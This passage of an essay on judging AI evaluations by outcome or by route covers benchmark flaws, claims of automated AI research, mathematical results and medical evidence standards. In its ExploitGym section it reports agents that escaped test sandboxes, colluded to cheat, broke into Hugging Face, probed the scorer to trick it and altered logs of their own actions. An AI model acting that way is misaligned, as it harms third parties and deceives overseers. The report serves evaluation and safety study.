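The customer-service test τ-bench lacked task validity. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the booking database ends up unchanged. An agent that does nothing but send empty replies passes all of these tasks. It outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable OpenAI model of the time.

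The distinction helps an examiner decide what to repair. If the check was bad, the examiner may be able to keep the agents' work and rescore it with a better check, as Zhu and colleagues did with the kernels. A stricter check of the τ-bench database would not help, because the database looks the same whether the agent understood the rules or did nothing. τ-bench needs different tasks, or a check that also looks at what the agent told the customer.

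Task validity can also help a test that judges only results address concerns about the route. If a task could be completed only with the target ability, nobody would need to ask how an agent completed it. Designers can't guarantee this, but the checklist suggests ways to get closer, such as keeping agents away from the answers and clearing data left over from earlier runs. It also recommends investigating odd results in pilot runs. For example, an agent that succeeds only on the difficult tasks has probably found a shortcut.

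Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity. Flaws can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to real websites had broken some of the checks, and one agent's score on the browser tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

Some newer benchmarks apply these lessons. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate agent calculates the score on data that the tested agent can't reach, and an auditing agent inspects every run for gaming. The researchers had first run a pilot study on unprotected code, then closed the shortcuts it exposed.

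### The break-in at Hugging Face

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark in the July 2026 incident, has an explicit rule about the route. An agent receives a known security flaw in real software and must turn it into a working attack. The agent proves that it got in by retrieving a secret code, called a flag. The run counts as a success only if an AI judge also finds that the agent used the flaw it was given.

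The second condition makes a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags on the benchmark's 898 tasks, but only 120 counted as successes. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, of which 157 counted. In most of the runs that didn't count and that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent had come across a nearby flaw that was easier to use. They exclude these runs because they want to compare agents on the same problem, and because defenders need to know how serious a particular flaw is. But they also call the unintended solutions an important sign of capability in their own right. The 120 successes are the right count for the claim that GPT-5.5 can exploit a given flaw, but the 210 flags are more relevant to someone worried about intruders, because an intruder can use any way in.

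The July runs went much further than using a different flaw. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

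These runs should count as failures on ExploitGym. The agents had worked out how to obtain flags without doing the tasks, and a flag obtained that way doesn't show whether the agent could exploit the flaw in question. OpenAI's version of the scorer would have passed these runs because it checked only the flag. Neither scorer could detect that the agents had broken into a real company's systems.

Yet the break-in is strong evidence that AI agents have reached a different milestone, the ability to attack well-defended real-world systems without human direction. The agents found previously unknown flaws in live software and combined them to reach Hugging Face's production servers. This is arguably harder than the assigned tasks, which supply the flaw. OpenAI (2026) concluded in July that abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings", and in August it called the incident a "warning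 shot". A safety assessor who recorded only a failed test would have left out the most important finding from the runs.

A single success shows that something can be done, but not how often it would work. Because the agents pooled their discoveries and used an enormous amount of computation, the incident is weaker evidence of what one agent could do alone. It also doesn't show how the same models would behave in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym runs more than a hundredfold. That lower tendency doesn't weaken the evidence of what the models can do.

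A lenient scoring rule misleads readers of a published test, and when developers use the same rule in training, it can also teach the next model to cheat. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software instead copied the original through a security hole and received a high reward.

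A strict rule also had an unwelcome effect. Some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a flag alone would not be enough, because a judge would check how they got it. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the correct flag, most often to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI says this brought them "no improvement on evaluation score". Greenblatt reports that they also tried to alter the records of their own actions, which a judge would need to tell which route they had taken.

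## When has AI research been automated?

In tests such as ExploitGym, an examiner sets the task and can inspect the records afterwards. When an AI company says it has automated part of its own research, nobody outside has set the tasks, and the company keeps the records. The claim is also harder to assess because the word "automated" includes a mechanism criterion. Machines must do work that people used to do, whereas a problem is solved once anyone has a correct answer.

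### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached this goal. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that people can direct to do "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

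The intern definition requires very little automation, since people may choose the problem, specify the task and direct the work. That is reasonable, because a human intern whose supervisor steps in twice a week is still doing an intern's job. The bigger gap is that the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, whether at one task in ten or nine in ten. Gear Live (2026) adds that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade.

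Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours of agent time. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures only how long the agents ran. It therefore doesn't show that research went three times as fast. For example, an agent that runs all night and finds nothing adds more than a full workday to the total.

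Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI says that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. The definition also includes longer tasks, of a few days.

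OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can change the success rate a great deal. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks and clearly fail at 20, and the other 40 outcomes are unclear. The published success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

A follow-up in November reported how often agents succeeded with no human intervention, which is closer to what most people mean by "automated". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

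OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. The improvement would be exaggerated if researchers learned what agents are bad at and stopped asking for it.

The September declaration is defensible under OpenAI's definition, because agents were doing a lot of well-defined research work under direction. But it would have misled anyone who took "automated" to mean that this work no longer needed people. Even in October, agents working alone failed at most tasks that would take a person half a day or more. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes on its headline page that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development".

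### Inputs, activity, outcomes and mechanisms

OpenAI's figures measure four different things: what the company puts into research, how much activity that produces, whether the work succeeds, and how much of it people still do.

| Measure | What OpenAI reported | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use by the median researcher, at list prices | Over $600 a day in August, $2,400 in October | Input |
| Agent running time | 3.1 workdays per human workday | Input |
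| Text and code generated by the median researcher's AI tools | Over 50 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025 | Activity |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest on record in August | Activity |
| Success on delegated tasks | Generally rose from January to July | Outcome |
| Successful 4-to-8-hour tasks with a human intervention | Over half | Mechanism |
| 2-to-4-hour tasks completed with no intervention | 46% in October | Outcome and mechanism |
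| Planning as a share of agents' output | Minimal | Mechanism |

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports the fifty-fold rise, which shows that activity can grow much faster than results. Nobody believes that OpenAI's research sped up fifty-fold in seven months. Similarly, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own codebase, but that doesn't mean Claude does 80% of Anthropic's research.

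OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), uses the headings "inputs", "process" and "outputs", and lists lines of code and experiments under the last. But a laboratory can change a million lines of code without getting a better model. The remaining output, an index of how capable OpenAI's models are, comes much closer to measuring what the research is meant to achieve.

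The share of planning in agents' output is also a weak measure, though it makes agents look less important. OpenAI measures this share in tokens, and a decision to abandon a project may take ten words, while the project's code takes a hundred thousand. Even if agents made all such decisions, planning might still be a minimal share of their output. OpenAI's separate statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue is therefore more informative than the token count.

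In the follow-up's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, each remaining person does 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much work as before. That gain is large but much less than 3.1 or 50, and it is based on guesses about a hypothetical trade. METR (2026) criticised a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, partly for its small sample and its framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

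### The thresholds in safety frameworks

Companies also have to decide whether AI has automated enough research to call for extra precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it either is a superhuman research scientist or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months.

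The "High" threshold is defined by the model's effect on research, while "Critical" can be met by either an ability or a speed. The intern milestone is easier to reach than "High", because it requires only an intern who can do well-defined tasks, and "High" requires the equivalent of a mid-career engineer. OpenAI could therefore declare the intern milestone without conceding that it had crossed a safety threshold.

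In August 2025, OpenAI assessed GPT-5 mainly on test tasks, such as reproducing code changes its own engineers had made and replicating published research, and concluded that the model was below the "High" threshold. These tests measured what the model could do, while the threshold was about how much it helped. A very capable model may help little if people have trouble fitting it into their work, and thousands of copies of a mediocre model running all day may help a great deal.

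Anthropic has moved from describing what AI can do towards describing how much it speeds up progress. In March 2025 it separated the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in scaling, as quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues policy documents. In version 3 of its policy, the test was instead whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic then found that readers could take this to mean doubling either the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and it clarified the definition in version 3.1. The readings differ because doubling researchers' productivity won't double the rate of progress if they all have to wait for the same computers.

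It has been difficult to tell whether AI has crossed such a threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic used internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey for its February 2026 risk report, but finds that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the best task-based tests had saturated by August, so they could no longer show that the models were safely below a threshold.

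In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An estimate this close to two can't support a confident yes or no, and "about two" would have been more informative to the public than "not yet".

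METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Crossing it would not have required Anthropic to stop anything. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals on its public safety roadmap at the automated-research threshold.

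### Should speed through sheer volume count?

Agents can speed up research even if they are worse than people at choosing ideas. Suppose a team of people tests 40 ideas a month and one in 20 works, so the team finds two improvements. Agents then take over and test 400 ideas a month. Only one in 100 works, but they find four improvements, twice as many as the team did.

This should count if the threshold is based on how much AI speeds up research. Such a threshold is meant to warn that more capable models will arrive sooner than society expects, and they will arrive just as soon whether the improvements came from insight or from trying everything. It should not count if the threshold requires a superhuman research scientist, because these agents are worse researchers than the people they replaced.

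The route also affects what further progress requires. To double progress again by volume, the agents would need to test 800 ideas a month, and the company would need enough computers to run the tests. If the agents' judgement instead improved to match the people's, the same 400 tests would produce 20 improvements. Forecasting research therefore means tracking computing power if progress comes from volume, or the models themselves if it comes from judgement.

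Faster coding can speed up research only so much. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 55%, of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace. Participants in a LessWrong discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, make the same point, and one adds that a team can test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

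METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks, until late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

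This is an outcome measure, so it can't show what caused the acceleration. A company that buys twice as many chips may improve its models faster without automating anything. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. So even when everyone agrees on the speed, whether AI has "doubled" progress can depend on a guess about causes.

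The answer can also depend on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress in 2024 and 2025, while version 3 of Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in METR's baseline period, doubling that rate is a larger acceleration than the policy required.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Still, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

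### A proof is correct by any route

Mathematics is a useful contrast because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The theorem is equally true whether a model found the proof by insight, after a million failed attempts or by copying it from a forgotten thesis.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years. That total would matter a great deal in a comparison with human mathematicians, but it has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, because a computer has checked the proof.

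A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Someone can use any of the 372 results without knowing about the other 3,600 problems, but estimating how the model would do on a new problem requires counting those too, because the successes alone don't show how often the model fails.

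Even in mathematics, an outcome criterion needs a reliable check. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) puts the share of papers with computer-checkable proof code at about 45%. The rest need human checking, and there it is sensible to consider the route, because a referee who knows that an author tends to make sign errors will look for them.

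A proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. People still have to confirm that the statement says what mathematicians meant to ask, because a valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't solve the problem.

### "Discovered by AI" is a claim about the route

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, said in a post he later deleted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Bloom's site listed them as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution.

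The mathematics was sound, and Bloom could now mark the problems as solved. GPT-5's search was also useful, because a solution that the keeper of the list has missed can be very hard to find. But "GPT-5 found solutions" falsely suggested that it had worked them out itself. The result counted as a success for the milestone "can search the mathematical literature" but was no evidence for "can solve open problems".

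Mathematicians who follow the Erdős problems, including Terence Tao, have since kept a public list that classifies AI contributions by what the AI did. The list has separate categories for solutions that AI produced on its own, joint work with people, literature searches, and translations of known proofs into a form that a computer can check. It also distinguishes AI solutions with no known predecessor from those for which someone later found an earlier solution. A solution can therefore change category when an old paper turns up, even though the proof stays the same.

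This is appropriate, because the categories describe the route and the old paper is evidence about it. That evidence is inconclusive, since a model may have seen the paper in training and reproduced its argument, or may have found the argument independently, as mathematicians often do. Failing to find an earlier solution also doesn't prove that none exists.

The Navier–Stokes result led to a more serious dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) also covers the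 dispute.

The two sides dispute how much of the discovery belongs to the agents, though both could be right about the mathematics. Choosing a promising method can be the hardest part of solving a problem. If OpenAI's staff learned from a rumour which method to try and pointed the agents towards it, people supplied a crucial idea, even though the agents did a great deal of difficult work. If the agents chose the method without such help, the proof is much stronger evidence that they could solve another famous problem that no human was close to solving.

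In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The proof shows that their approach was productive, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI knew in September. Because they relied heavily on AI, the proof doesn't fit neatly under "discovered by AI" or "discovered by people", and a description of who did what would be more useful than either label.

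### Research without a proof checker

Most AI research is more like deciding which experiment to run, or which of twenty graphs matters, than like proving a theorem. No program can check such decisions, so somebody has to judge the quality of the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own research, using the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met that standard on any task.

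GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company choosing between them by benchmark would have missed most of the difference. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings.

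These results don't refute OpenAI's intern claim, because an intern doesn't have to work at the level of an employee, and Epoch's tasks were not OpenAI's. But they are a reason to be careful with OpenAI's success rates. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded, and if that classifier has a similar bias, the true success rates are lower than the published ones. Human reviewers could check this by grading a random sample of the same tasks.

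Other evidence also suggests that benchmarks overstate how much research AI can do alone. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI with estimates for the same models based on benchmark scores. The estimated lengths were 33 times the actual ones. Part of the gap may arise because benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, but the gap still matters because real research often has neither.

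*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., March 2026) proposes metrics that cover more of the question than any one company's figures. Some track inputs, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. Others concern the mechanism, including how researchers spend their time, how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and what they permit AI systems to do. Chan and colleagues also want companies to record cases where AI systems subvert the research process and to review how well human oversight worked. They recommend using the metrics together because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

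If a company spends more on agents while its researchers devote as much time as before to the same tasks, the agents are probably doing additional work rather than replacing the researchers' work. If researchers stop writing code and spend their days checking it, coding may be automated, but research is not. If they also stop checking, research may look fully automated only because nobody is looking for mistakes.

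The proposal also includes randomised trials, in which a company could let chance decide which tasks researchers may use AI agents for, then compare how long the tasks take and how good the results are with and without agents. Because both groups of tasks would have the same chips and similar staff, any consistent difference would be due to the agents. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these trials take much more effort than a staff survey. The trials would also measure only the effect on individual tasks, and a laboratory that finishes every task twice as fast may still wait just as long for its next big training run.

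## Does medicine require proof that a treatment works, or an account of how?

The randomised trials that Chan and colleagues propose for AI research come from medicine, where regulators have long had to choose between outcome and mechanism criteria. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works, but doesn't have to show how.

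### The legal standard

US law has required "substantial evidence" of a drug's effectiveness since 1962. The law firm briefing *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) quotes the definition, under which the company needs adequate and well-controlled investigations that support a fair conclusion that "the drug will have the effect it purports or is represented to have". A well-controlled investigation compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, or with a reliable record of how such patients usually fare. The definition doesn't mention how the drug acts on the body.

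The FDA long took this to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, its chance of passing two independent trials is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. A second trial with different doctors and patients may also expose a fault in the first.

Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", and about half of the drugs it approved in 2025 had only one large late-stage trial behind them. In February 2026, the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, wrote in a medical journal that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. The confirmatory evidence can include research on the drug's mechanism. They would still consider asking for two trials if a drug had a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action", or if the trial measured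 only a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. The article was not formal guidance, but under the policy it describes, a company could skip the second trial if its drug's mechanism was well understood. It would still have to run the first.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Lithium shows that a drug can be legally approved without a known mechanism. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and the FDA approved it in 1970. For decades its US label carried the statement that "the specific biochemical mechanism of lithium action in mania is unknown".

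The epilepsy drug levetiracetam, which the FDA approved in 1999, is a more recent case. In one of its main trials, about 40% of patients on the higher dose had their seizures cut by at least half, compared with 7% on placebo. The label describes the precise mechanism as "unknown". In 2004, researchers found that the drug binds to SV2A, a protein in nerve endings, but this only begins to explain why seizures stop.

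Levetiracetam had also shown no effect in the two standard animal screening tests for epilepsy drugs. If regulators had insisted that new drugs work in the familiar way, patients would have gone without a very useful medicine.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the 1980s, cardiologists knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. They also had a good explanation, since an extra beat at the wrong moment can set off a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats very well. Many doctors reasoned that the drugs would therefore save lives, and prescribed them even to patients who had hardly noticed the extra beats.

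There was evidence for each step of the argument, but nobody had tested the conclusion. In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test it. The surrogate endpoint was the number of extra beats on a day-long heart recording, and the investigators wanted to know how suppressing those beats affected deaths.

The investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs to see whether the extra beats went away. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main comparison. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. This design should have favoured the drugs, because it excluded patients for whom the drugs had already failed.

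The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989, after patients had been in it for an average of ten months. Echt, Liebson and colleagues gave the final count in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
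| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer, but 17 of 665 patients died in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

The most likely explanation is that encainide and flecainide slow the heart's electrical signals. In muscle damaged by a heart attack, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the rhythm that doctors wanted to prevent. Cardiologists already knew that such drugs sometimes caused dangerous rhythms, but they had badly underestimated how often this would happen in these patients.

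The original reasoning was incomplete rather than false. Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but the drugs also affected survival in another way. A doctor treating patients one at a time could hardly have discovered this. When a heart-attack survivor dies suddenly, the disease appears to be the cause, and only a comparison group can show that fewer patients would have died without the drugs.

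### When can a surrogate replace the real outcome?

The statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for trusting a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, published in 1989, the year the heart drugs failed. Let Z be the treatment a patient gets, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, but Prentice also required that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

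The surrogate must capture all of the treatment's effect on the outcome, so that once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient got doesn't help us predict the outcome.

An invented example shows why prediction alone is not enough. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of those with few. On placebo, 30% of patients have few extra beats, and on the drug 90% do. If Prentice's condition holds, we should expect 8.2% of patients to die on placebo (0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 10%) and 4.6% on the drug (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10%).

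Suppose the drug also kills 6% of patients for reasons unrelated to extra beats. The death rate on the drug is then 10.6%, higher than on placebo. Yet within each group, patients with few extra beats still do better than patients with many. Someone who looked only at that correlation would have no reason to doubt the surrogate.

A benchmark score is a surrogate of this kind. Here S is the score, T is how well the model does at real work, and Z is how its developers built and trained it. Prentice's condition means that once a buyer knows the score, knowing the model's history doesn't improve the forecast of how well it will do at real work. Contamination breaks the condition, because a 90% from a model that has seen the questions is weaker evidence that it will do well at real work than a 90% from one that hasn't. The shortcut in the chest X-ray networks also broke it, because their scores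 depended on which hospital an image came from. The condition gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that the route doesn't matter, which is that someone who only wants a forecast can ignore the route if the score satisfies the condition.

The condition is hard to check because doing so takes trials that measure both the surrogate and the true outcome, and surrogates are meant to make such trials unnecessary. Even a large trial that finds no leftover effect of treatment can't prove that there is none. A surrogate that works for one kind of drug may also fail for another that acts differently, just as a benchmark that predicted real work well for last year's models may stop doing so when developers change their training methods.

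Regulators use surrogates anyway, because waiting for deaths can take many years. The FDA accepts some well-established surrogates, such as blood pressure, as grounds for full approval. For serious diseases, it can also grant "accelerated approval" when a surrogate is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It normally requires the company to run further trials to confirm the benefit.

### How the Royal Navy lost its cure for scurvy

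In the heart trial, doctors trusted an account of how a treatment worked without checking the result. The history of scurvy is nearly the reverse. In 1747 James Lind, a Royal Navy surgeon, took twelve sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different treatment, such as cider, vinegar or sea water. The two who ate oranges and lemons did best, and one of them was fit for duty after six days. The Navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and scurvy soon became rare on its ships.

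Nobody yet knew about vitamin C, which people with scurvy lack. A common theory was that the juice worked because it was acidic. In the 1860s the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the British West Indies, which were just as sour and came from British growers. But lime juice has much less vitamin C than lemon juice, and exposure to air and copper during processing destroyed some of it. In 1918, Harriette Chick and colleagues found in animal experiments that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice.

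Hardly anyone noticed the change at first, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors reached fresh food before they fell ill. In 1875–76, scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition that had brought lime juice, although the sledging parties, who suffered most, had largely gone without it. Faith in citrus still declined, and by the early twentieth century many doctors blamed scurvy on tainted meat.

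Anyone who had known about vitamin C would have checked the limes for it, which partly supports the lesson people often draw from this story, that it is dangerous to use a cure without knowing how it works. But a trial of lime juice on long voyages would also have exposed the problem. The Navy's good results had all come from lemons, and the acid theory made a new trial seem unnecessary. A captain with no theory might have been more reluctant to change the recipe.

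People apply every test result to something slightly different from what they tested. To decide whether the difference matters, they need either a new test or a correct explanation of the old result. An AI company makes this kind of judgement when it tests one version of a model and releases another.

### Does a causal claim need both kinds of evidence?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that medicine normally needs both proof that a treatment works and an account of how it works. Others now call this the Russo–Williamson thesis, and Williamson restates it in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (2019). According to the thesis, to establish that A causes B, researchers normally have to establish that A and B are correlated, even after allowing for other factors that might explain the link, and that some mechanism connects A to B and can account for the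 correlation.

The main argument is that a correlation between A and B can arise in many ways. Perhaps B causes A, or doctors treated the two groups differently, or the researchers measured so many outcomes that one was bound to correlate by chance. Even a genuine correlation may be due to a common cause that nobody thought to measure. If A causes B, something has to link them, so Williamson concludes that researchers haven't established that A causes B until they have established that such a link exists.

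His example is the International Agency for Research on Cancer's review of mobile phones. Two large studies had found a correlation between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers. The evidence for any mechanism was weak, so the agency did not consider causation established, though it didn't rule it out.

The thesis requires researchers to show that a mechanism exists, but not to know its details, so lithium is not an obvious counterexample. Williamson also counts clinical studies as a possible source of evidence about mechanisms. If enough good trials can show by themselves that some mechanism must be at work, the thesis is much easier to accept, but it also requires little more of a drug that has done well in such trials. The word "normally" allows for cases such as a blood clot caused by a failure to treat, since no physical process can start from something that didn't happen.

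The thesis does conflict with evidence-based medicine, which ranks kinds of evidence and puts trials at or near the top. One ranking for training doctors put animal and test-tube research below expert opinion. Williamson thinks this undervalues evidence that can help researchers spot a biased trial or judge whether its results will hold for other patients.

In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making* (2011), the philosopher of medicine Jeremy Howick argued that good controlled studies can establish that a treatment works without any reasoning about mechanisms. Such reasoning often fails because people know only part of the mechanism, or because the body responds in unexpected ways, as it did to the heart drugs. But Howick would accept it as evidence where these problems can be overcome, so his view is more moderate than the evidence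 rankings that put such reasoning at the bottom.

Other critics go further and hold that either kind of evidence can be enough. Landes, Osimani and Poellinger argued in 2018 that evidence that the effect varies with the cause is sufficient but not necessary to establish causation. The cancer agency's practice gives them some support. In 2012 it classified benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and tobacco smoke, as a cause of cancer in humans. It had no studies of people exposed to that chemical alone, and relied instead on animal experiments and strong evidence of how the chemical damages DNA. A defender of the thesis could reply that the animal experiments supplied the correlation, and that people exposed to soot and similar mixtures get cancer more often.

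I̶n practice the two sides differ less about whether a large, well-run trial is convincing than about what to do without one.

### The plausible mechanism framework

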